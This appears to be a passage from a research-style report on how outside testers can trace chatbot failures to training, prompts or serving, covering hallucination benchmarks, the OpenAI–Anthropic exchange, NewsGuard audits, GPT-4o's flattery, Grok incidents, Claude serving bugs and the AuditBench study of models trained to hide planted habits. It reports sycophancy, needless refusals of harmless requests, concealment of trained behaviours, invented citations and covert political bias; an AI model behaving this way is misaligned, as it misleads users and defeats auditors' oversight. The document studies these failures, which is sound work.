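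Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the field mostly uses the rule with no penalty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A vendor that trains its models to do well on such tests, or picks the version that scores best, will tend to end up with something like A. This argument about incentives doesn't show what any particular vendor rewards in training.

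Pre-training matters too, because it determines how many facts a model learns. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has only been pre-trained should get some facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. A vendor with better data may therefore have fewer errors at every threshold.

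A third possibility is that a system misjudges its own chances. Suppose system C has the same knowledge as B and the same 60% threshold, but estimates a 70% chance of being right on questions where its actual chance is 50%. It will answer 80 questions and get 17.5 wrong, seven times as many as B.

### Telling the three causes apart

To compare knowledge, a tester can ask both systems to guess whenever they would otherwise decline. If B knows as much as A, it should get about 17 of its 50 declined questions right and reach A's total of 64.5. If it gets only five right, A probably knows more.

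To test A's confidence threshold for answering, a tester can add an instruction to each question that gives the confidence required to answer and the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. The tester could run the same questions with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If A made about as few errors as B once the instruction asked for 60% confidence, the original gap would come from A's default behaviour. If A still answered everything, either it could not recognise its weak answers or its training had made it ignore the instruction.

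Asking the same question several times helps to separate those two cases. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn. A model that had firmly learned a wrong date would have repeated it. The scattered answers indicate that the model was uncertain and could in principle have declined to answer, so a low threshold for answering is the more likely cause.

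None of these tests rules out the system prompt, so the tester should start with the API.

### A benchmark that counts abstentions

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models in roughly this way. The benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models have no search or other tools. Each question follows an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another AI model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

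Their *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

By this measure, A in the example has a hallucination rate of 100% and B has a rate of 5%, even though they know the same things. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this is a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, so the ideal threshold is 50%.

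The formulas make it possible to work out how often each model was wrong in the first results, from November 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were right equally often, so GPT-5's extra errors probably don't come from knowing less. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5 and fewer than half as many wrong ones, so it plainly knew less and was more willing to abstain.

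The differences have since grown. In October 2026 the firm released a harder version with 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions right and a main score of 67. These figures imply that it got about 12% of questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%.

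That is another fourteenfold gap, but the hallucination rate exaggerates it. Claude gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini would have given 4 if it had got nothing right and 2 if it had got half the questions right, so the gap in wrong answers is at least threefold and perhaps sixfold. Wrong answers per question is the better measure for someone who relies on every answer, while the hallucination rate is better for judging what a model does when it doesn't know. A low hallucination rate evidently doesn't require much knowledge, since the third-lowest on the board, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, judging by its name.

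The hallucination rate can also rise when a model makes no additional errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. Its next version learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions and changes in no other way. It still makes 10 errors, but its rate rises to 33% because the denominator, the questions it didn't get right, has shrunk from 50 to 30. Something similar happened when Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but the share of all questions that the model got wrong rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and the share that it got right rose by the same 1.8 points.

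Kalai and colleagues would probably object to the instruction "Only answer if you are confident" because it sets no threshold for confidence. They argue that without a stated threshold, no single model can be the best unless it is always right. One vendor's model may treat 50% as confident, while another's may require 90%. Part of the gap between vendors could then come from how their models interpret "confident", although training presumably shapes that interpretation too.

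The firm's overall ranking now gives vendors a reason to train models to abstain. It gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines to answer the other 20%, one more guess improves its ranking only if the guess has a better than 77% chance of being right. If Kalai and colleagues are right about the influence of leaderboards, this one should lead to more cautious models.

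### Refusals and errors in the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models on two sets of factual questions, with search off. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, which outsiders cannot arrange. Relaxing them makes filters a less likely cause of the refusals.

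The Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. GPT-4o had the best results of all on these questions, so the difference didn't apply to all of OpenAI's models.

So far the comparison resembles the one between A and B. But on the other set, SimpleQA, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. A higher threshold mostly removes doubtful answers, which is why B in the example has 19 right answers for every wrong one and A has fewer than 2. A difference in thresholds alone would therefore not produce similar ratios. Either the Claude models knew less, so declining only brought their ratio level with o3's, or they declined many questions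 they would have got right.

OpenAI's examples give some support to each explanation. Opus 4 declined to write about the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, whose biography o3 got right. Sonnet 4 refused, on privacy grounds, to name the building where an Indian YouTuber had married, and Opus 4 named it correctly. Sonnet 4's refusal had nothing to do with confidence, so a tester who counted it as an abstention would misjudge the model's confidence threshold. But Sonnet 4 also declined 81% of questions about music and entertainment and was right on only 25% of those it answered. A model whose confidence tracked its accuracy and whose threshold was high would have done much better on the few questions it answered.

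The comparison was also somewhat unfair to OpenAI's models, because SimpleQA uses questions chosen to be hard for ChatGPT. OpenAI suggests that the models also make errors because developers optimise them on the assumption that a browsing tool is available, and they struggle without one. When OpenAI allowed browsing, the questions were almost trivial for current models. Turning search off isolates the model, but it can also cause failures that users of the product would rarely see.

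### From 31% non-responses to none

Thresholds can also move over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. In August 2025, it put ten false claims to the chatbots, each in a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

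NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. For the two months before that, the figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025):

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
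|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The "debunked" figures for the two Augusts are what remains after subtracting the other two. The chatbots also debunked more claims than a year earlier, which the headline about doubling omits. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while false answers rose by 17 and correct ones by 14. A lower threshold for answering would produce this pattern. In 2024, about 26% of the answers the chatbots gave were false (18 out of 69). If nothing else changed, about 55% of the additional answers were false (17 out of 31), as one would expect if the chatbots had previously declined the harder prompts.

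NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots adopted web search. They stopped declining to answer because their data ended at some date, and began repeating what they found on a web where propagandists had deliberately planted false claims. This explanation is convincing for one kind of non-response, because a model with no information about last week has good reason to decline, and search removes that reason.

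But NewsGuard mentions a second kind, where a chatbot would not discuss a sensitive subject, and search alone doesn't explain why those refusals ended. Copilot had search in the Tow Center's test and still declined more often than it answered. Kalai and colleagues also note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a scoring rule that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. So the rate probably reached zero partly because vendors also changed their training, instructions or filters.

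The timing supports this a little. Chatbots with search were common by early 2025, but non-responses still fell from 12% to 0% between June and August. But the monthly figures don't show false answers simply replacing non-responses. In July both fell. In August false answers rose by 15 points, and at most 5 of those points can have come from the drop in non-responses. The rest must have another source, perhaps that month's choice of claims.

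Swings of that size are not surprising when each audit uses only about ten claims. If answers about the same claim are as strongly correlated as assumed earlier for the broadcasters' questions, the margin of error on a change between two audits is about 14 points. The year's 17-point rise in false answers is slightly larger than that, and the 31-point fall in non-responses is much larger.

NewsGuard's monthly audits gave only combined figures until September 2025, when its anniversary report published individual vendors' scores (NewsGuard, 2025). The earlier audits therefore can't show which vendors stopped declining to answer, or whether they stopped when they introduced search.

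A tester could compare the two explanations by sending the same false claims through the API with search on and with search off. If turning search off brought back most of the non-responses, NewsGuard would be largely right. If the model answered just as often without search, its threshold for answering would have changed. The tester could also give the model a fixed set of pages, half of them unreliable, and measure how often it repeats false claims from them.

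Chatbots also do not automatically pass on polluted search results. NPR and NewsGuard found in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, and a chatbot as failing when it did not challenge the false claim at all. Chatbots that simply repeated search results should not have done better. The newer systems were therefore filtering the material, either by selecting better sources or by using a model that had learned to discount unreliable ones.

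### Sycophancy and needless refusal

Sycophancy is another failure that post-training could easily produce. If human raters favor answers that agree with them even slightly more often than they should, training will make the model more likely to agree with users, including when the user is wrong. In 2025, OpenAI blamed changes in training for an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o.

The quarrel test by Wang and colleagues can be used to compare vendors through the API, where subscription plans don't matter. Gemini 3 Flash Fast sided with the writer both times in 14% of cases, the lowest share of any model, and GPT 5.3 Instant did so in 32%, the highest. The margin of error on that 18-point difference is about 11 points, and it would be wider after allowing for the choice of the two most extreme models. The gap is probably real but much smaller than the gaps in abstention. Two of OpenAI's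 models differed almost as much, at 15% and 32%, so a label such as "OpenAI's models are sycophantic" would hide most of the variation.

A model may side with the writer because it favours whoever is asking, or because its verdict is uncertain and follows the framing. A tester can separate these causes by adding a third version that describes the quarrel from outside, with neither person as the writer. If the model gives the same verdict on that version every time but changes it when one of the two people is the writer, the writer's presence is affecting the answer. If its verdicts on the neutral version vary from run to run, uncertainty is at least part of the problem.

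Short tests can also miss the worst cases. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that in Anthropic's half of the 2025 exchange, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who appeared to hold delusional beliefs, especially as conversations grew longer. Kirgis and colleagues saw a large difference of this sort between GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API.

Anthropic also found that o3 often refused harmless requests. OpenAI had found o3 much readier than Claude to answer factual questions, so refusal involves more than one behavior. A model can readily state doubtful facts and still be quick to refuse requests that sound dangerous. Testers should count the two behaviors separately because vendors train for each on its own.

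Interpreting a model's rate of needless refusals also requires knowing how often it refuses harmful requests. Suppose vendor A's model refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests and 90 of 100 harmful ones, while vendor B's refuses 4 and 60. A's model refuses five times as many harmless requests, but in the usual statistical model of such decisions, the two are almost equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and A's refuses at a lower level of risk. If B's model had also refused 90 harmful requests while still refusing only 4 harmless ones, it would be better at telling them apart.

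### When the failure persists through the API

AA-Omniscience tests models without the consumer app or web search, and the gaps between models are still very large. This is the easiest evidence to get that the model itself is responsible for the failures, but it doesn't show whether the cause is post-training or pre-training. Comparing right answers as well as wrong ones helps to separate the two, as with GPT-5 and Grok 4.

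A failure that persists through the API can still come from a filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Claude Fable 5, explains that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request through the API, the tester received a refusal. The tester could then count it as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer. According to the article, the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. An outsider who didn't know about the safeguards could have mistaken this for an extreme case of overcautious post-training.

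The replacement answers are a less visible problem because they make Fable 5's published score a blend of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) let the older model answer in its place and recorded this on about 8% of tasks in its overall index, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A tester studying one model's threshold should exclude those questions for every vendor and check whether the gap changes.

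### When the failure changes between releases

Vendors often train several releases from one pre-trained base model. If two such releases differ sharply in a failure, something after pre-training must have changed. Hallucination rates have changed greatly between recent releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the rate fell by 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models have sometimes changed in the opposite direction, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain.

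Stable accuracy is compatible with a change of threshold. A model that declines more questions should lose some lucky guesses, but the loss can be tiny. Suppose system A from the example began to decline only the 20 questions on which it had a 10% chance of being right. It would lose 2 right answers and avoid 18 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall from 64.5% to 62.5%, and its hallucination rate from 100% to 47%. That is close to the change OpenAI achieved, and it requires no new knowledge.

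This test is limited because outsiders seldom know whether two releases share a base model. A small step in the version number suggests that they do but doesn't prove it, and GPT-6 Astra may well have had a new base. A tester can get indirect evidence by forcing both releases to answer several hundred obscure questions. Models with the same base should answer mostly the same questions correctly. If one correctly answers many that the other misses, either the base is new or the vendor has trained the old one further on new text.

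The new release may share a base model with the old one but still have different hidden instructions, more reasoning time or a new filter. The tester can hold reasoning time roughly constant by choosing the same setting for both, although "max" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each release.

### When the tuned model fails and its base does not

Some developers publish a model's weights from both before and after post-training. A tester can then run the two versions on the same hardware, without a vendor's filter, router or search in between. This comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart that makes this kind of comparison for GPT-4, before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers. On multiple-choice questions, the earlier version was well *calibrated*, meaning that about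 80% of the answers to which it gave an 80% probability were right. The later version was noticeably less calibrated. OpenAI made this comparison itself, since it has not published GPT-4's weights.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version takes care, because a base model doesn't behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with another question. The tester first has to show it several examples of questions and answers, including some answered "I don't know" to show that abstaining is an option. The tuned model should get the same examples. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to each answer can also show whether the tuned model's probabilities no longer reflect uncertainty, or still do but the model answers anyway.

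The test is less suitable for wrong facts, since a base model already produces plenty of them. Post-training can add a habit of stating them confidently, or a habit of declining to answer. Sycophancy is difficult to test for a different reason: a base model has no user to please until the tester writes one into the text, and if it then fails to flatter that user, it may only have failed to recognise the situation.

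A clear difference between the base and tuned versions doesn't show which part of post-training caused the failure, because post-training usually combines several rounds of examples and rewards, and the comparison covers all of them at once. The chat format used with tuned models, which sometimes includes default instructions, can also change the answers by itself. A tester can check for that by removing the instructions and giving the base model the same format. The vendors involved in the largest gaps in failure rates, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, don't publish the weights of their leading models. A test on an open-weight model can show that post-training can cause a failure, but not that it caused the one in Gemini or ChatGPT.

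## How outside explanations compare with known causes

In 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each published the cause of a failure that outsiders had already tried to explain. Comparing their accounts with the earlier guesses gives some idea of how good outside explanations are. Researchers have also planted failures in models and measured how often an investigator finds them.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

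On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they said. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) compared the instructions from before and after the Sunday change. Someone had tricked ChatGPT into revealing both. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee had just written that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison concluded that the old prompt had caused the sycophancy.

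OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post did not mention whether the old system prompt had played a part, and Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post relatively thin.

Willison's guess about the prompt was reasonable but wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) puts the cause in post-training. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Willison added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about vibes was not the cause, and that other observers thought it had been in the prompt for much longer.

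Willison inferred that the old prompt had caused the flattery because OpenAI's fix was to change the prompt. According to OpenAI, the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but a prompt can also suppress a habit that comes from training. A tester could have separated the two explanations by running the old and updated models with each prompt. The old model would also have flattered users when given the line about vibes if that line were enough to cause flattery, while only the updated model would have flattered them if training were the cause.

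That test needs API access to both versions of the model. Dated copies of the prompt would have been easier to get. A March copy that already contained the line would have shown that the line alone wasn't enough to cause the outcry, since the March version of ChatGPT hadn't caused one.

Neither test would have led anyone to the thumbs-up ratings. But an outsider who asked ChatGPT about a set of forum quarrels on 25 April would have had better evidence of the flattery than OpenAI had when it approved the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

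OpenAI's account is more believable because the company admits it overrode its testers' doubts. The timing also fits, since the flattery began with the new model. However, OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the role of the thumbs-up ratings remains the company's hypothesis.

### Grok and South Africa

For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, whatever the question. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

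404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* includes speculation from two computer scientists. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought that xAI had put extra text in front of users' questions. He reasoned that a change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he said xAI might instead have trained the model too hard on a small set of new examples or directly adjusted its internal handling of the topic, much as Anthropic had once made a version of Claude constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

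The Golden Gate example weakens Guzdial's first reason because it shows that a change inside a model can also affect its answers to unrelated questions. His point about speed is evidence against retraining, but less clearly against a direct adjustment.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that on 16 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made in the early hours of 14 May. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the statement gave few details but essentially confirmed the leading theory. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, so there was good reason to suspect the prompt from the start. Grok had also given the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the change. Platformer rightly gives this little weight, because chatbots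 invent such things.

While the problem lasted, an outsider could have sent the baseball question to Grok through xAI's API, without the instructions used on X. If the API's answers had stuck to baseball, it would have been unlikely that xAI had retrained a model shared by X and the API. But xAI could still have adjusted only the copy that served X, so the test would not have proved that the prompt was at fault.

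The sudden start and quick end support xAI's account. xAI also posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can follow later changes. But no test of Grok's answers could confirm or refute xAI's claim that the change was "unauthorized", because that depends on who approved it.

### Grok and the old instructions

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

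Several outside explanations appeared within days. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to the new line and thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had removed the line, and quoted a data ethics lecturer who was not surprised because chatbots learn from unfiltered online text. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* considered whether posts on X had made the training data more hateful over the years, but argued that this would not explain such a change after a single update.

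xAI published its own explanation late on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had brought an old set of instructions back into use. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI tested the effect of removing parts of them and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The result was that Grok went along with extremist posts when it should have challenged them or declined.

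If xAI's explanation is accurate, outsiders were right to blame the instructions but identified the wrong line in them. They could hardly have found the right one, because the line about offending people does not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, as Willison (2025) observed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. For the same reason, outsiders can't use those prompts to verify xAI's explanation.

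Outsiders could still have used timing to test the two explanations. The public line was in place by the end of the weekend, and the software update followed late on Monday. Grok's replies on X were public, so outsiders could have counted the offensive ones hour by hour. A steady stream from Sunday onwards would have pointed to the public line, and a jump after 11 p.m. on Monday would have pointed to the update.

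According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt used after the repair still included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they had good empirical support. If the antisemitic posts stopped anyway, a line of that kind was probably not enough to cause them. This is only a rough test because xAI changed other instructions at the same time.

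xAI's statement blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. Elon Musk, who owns the company, gave a different impression a day later. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post in which he describes spending hours on the system prompt and finding "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both could be true, since the old instructions may have triggered something that Grok had learned in training. A tester could give the three lines and the same extremist threads to several vendors' models through their APIs. If only Grok joined in, its training would be part of the explanation.

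The New York Times later ran a controlled test, which most outside explanations lack. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Times reporters sent Grok's API 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and applied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

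The reporters changed only the prompt, so they could show that the prompts affected Grok's politics. This is much stronger evidence than pointing to a suspicious line. But a test built from published prompts could not have included the old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, so it leaves that episode unexplained.

### "MechaHitler" for a second reason

A few days later, a new version, Grok 4, also called itself MechaHitler, and xAI traced the name to web search. Willison (2025), in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, quotes the company's explanation of 15 July that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier incident. Anyone who counted how often Grok used the name would have treated two faults with different causes as one. Repeating the surname question with search switched off would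 have distinguished them.

xAI also explained why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions when someone asked for its own. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and then searched for what the company or Musk had said. Willison had already suggested much the same explanation. He could read the model's reasoning and its system prompt, which, according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*, contained no explicit instruction to look for Musk's views.

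This explanation came closer to a full mechanism than any other outside guess about Grok, and Willison reached it before xAI published anything. Most products show much less than Grok does of what happens between question and answer. xAI's engineers may also have relied on the same visible reasoning, in which case their agreement with Willison adds little. The searches are better evidence than the model's stated reasons for them, because the system actually did search for Musk's posts.

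### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that it had got worse. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post on the developer blog I Like Kill Nerds, describes "dumber edits", lost context and contradictions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traces the problems to the software and hardware that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

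| Fault | Started | What users could notice | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| A bug in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | Odd word choices | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

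An outsider would not think to test for the cause of the third fault. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find them. With some combinations of model and workload, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely word. A patch from December 2024 accidentally hid the bug until August, when engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the problem it was for.

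Anthropic also insists in its post that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Some users had presumably suspected that it did, and outsiders could not have ruled this out from Claude's answers.

All three of these faults affected Anthropic's API, so testing through the API would not have shown that they were serving problems. A tester who used the API to compare Claude with its rivals in late August could easily have blamed the faults on Anthropic's training.

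Comparing Claude's failure rate through Anthropic's API with its rate through Amazon's or Google's cloud service would have prevented this mistake. Amazon's service misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and Google's less than 0.0004%, and the other two faults affected neither service. If Claude had failed more often through Anthropic's API than through Google's service on the same questions, the cause would probably have been how Anthropic ran the model.

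Such a comparison can require a very large sample. The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong server. Suppose Claude normally fails on 10% of a tester's questions, but on 30% of those sent to the wrong server. Its overall failure rate would then rise to only 10.16%, and a tester would need more than half a million questions on each side of the comparison to detect the difference reliably. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong server. The overall failure rate would then have been 13.2%, and about 1,600 questions on each side would have been enough.

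A tester could have done much better by comparing conversations rather than averages. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages from the same user were likely to go there too. Under the same assumptions, a misrouted conversation would have a failure rate of 30% and a correctly routed one 10%, and about 60 questions in each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Strong clustering of failures within certain conversations suggests a routing problem, because a change to the weights would affect all conversations alike. A tester could have recognized the stray Thai characters as a fault without statistics, since they almost never appear in a normal English answer.

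Even Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The engineers could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, so they had only a plausible cause for that model, though they removed the suspect code there as a precaution.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log, supports parts of this account because it dates the discovery of two of the faults to before the full explanation. Outside specialists can examine code in the explanation that reproduces some of the behaviour behind the third fault. They have only Anthropic's word for the percentages of affected requests and the denial about server load.

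### How much to trust a vendor's account

Outsiders named the right layer for both Grok incidents and the wrong one for GPT-4o. This record overstates their skill, because their leading guess was the system prompt each time. Someone who blamed the system prompt for every sudden failure would have done equally well without looking at any evidence. Willison's explanation of Grok 4's searches is more impressive, since he had read the prompt and ruled out a direct instruction.

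The vendors' accounts are also self-interested. A company that has embarrassed itself would rather blame an employee acting without permission, outdated code or an infrastructure bug than a decision by its managers. Such explanations may still be true, and the two about Grok's instructions are quite plausible. Details that outsiders can check later and admissions that make the company look worse should count for more than apologies.

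How much outsiders can check depends on the vendor. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, credits xAI with regularly publishing Grok's full system prompts and Anthropic with publishing and logging those for Claude. Anthropic's published versions don't apply to its API and leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The institute found no such transparency for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. If Google blamed Gemini's missing links on an old instruction, outsiders would have even less to check that claim against than they had for Grok.

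All of these incidents were sudden changes, which made them easier to explain than a lasting gap between vendors. Outsiders could compare the system with its own recent past and look for whatever had changed on the same day. Gemini had the worst sourcing in both of the broadcasters' tests, which were half a year apart. Its sourcing problem had no publicly visible start date, so timing offers much less help in explaining it.

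### Finding planted behaviours

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an investigator should find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI agent try to find them.

The researchers planted each of 14 habits in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some models flattered every user, some agreed with users who were wrong, some invented citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy. For each habit, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the habit.

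At first, many of the models admitted their habits when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training gave a model examples of answers that revealed nothing. The stronger training also penalised it for admitting its habits.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold conversations with a model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the habit. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool. These were some of the results:

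| The agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion | about 35% |
| Conversation and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text that lacks the usual conversation format. It may then reveal things it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. The agent rarely used this tool well on its own, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool at all. When a helper model wrote many varied openings for the agent to use, the success rate rose by more than 20 points.

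The three best tools were all black-box tools with a helper model. *White-box* tools, which need access to the weights to read or alter a model's internal calculations, helped with some models but never matched those three. Steering a model towards honesty even made the results worse, because the model often reported faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Someone testing ChatGPT or Gemini through a chat window couldn't use raw text completion or replace the system prompt, as the agent could. The 35.5% for conversation alone is therefore a better guide than the 58% to what such a tester could achieve.

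The training method mattered more than most of the tools. Across all the tools, the agent found the habit in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and received the milder training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training. No tool raised the success rate on the latter models by more than 2.1 points over plain conversation. Outsiders don't know how a vendor trained its model, so they can't tell which figure is more relevant. Habits in real models may be even harder to find, because the planted ones came from a short, narrow round of training. But a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more.

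The agent found some habits much more easily than others. It reliably noticed flattery, which appears in ordinary answers. When it could only talk to the models, it detected those that agreed with mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. Given summaries of conversations by Petri, a program that tests models through longer exchanges, it detected them in 41. But the summaries also distracted it from another habit, withholding information from users who might harm animals, which it detected in 37 runs, down from 60.

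The agent also misread good evidence. One model it tested had a habit of becoming more and more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Human testers could also mislabel a failure at first and then look for the cause of the wrong problem.

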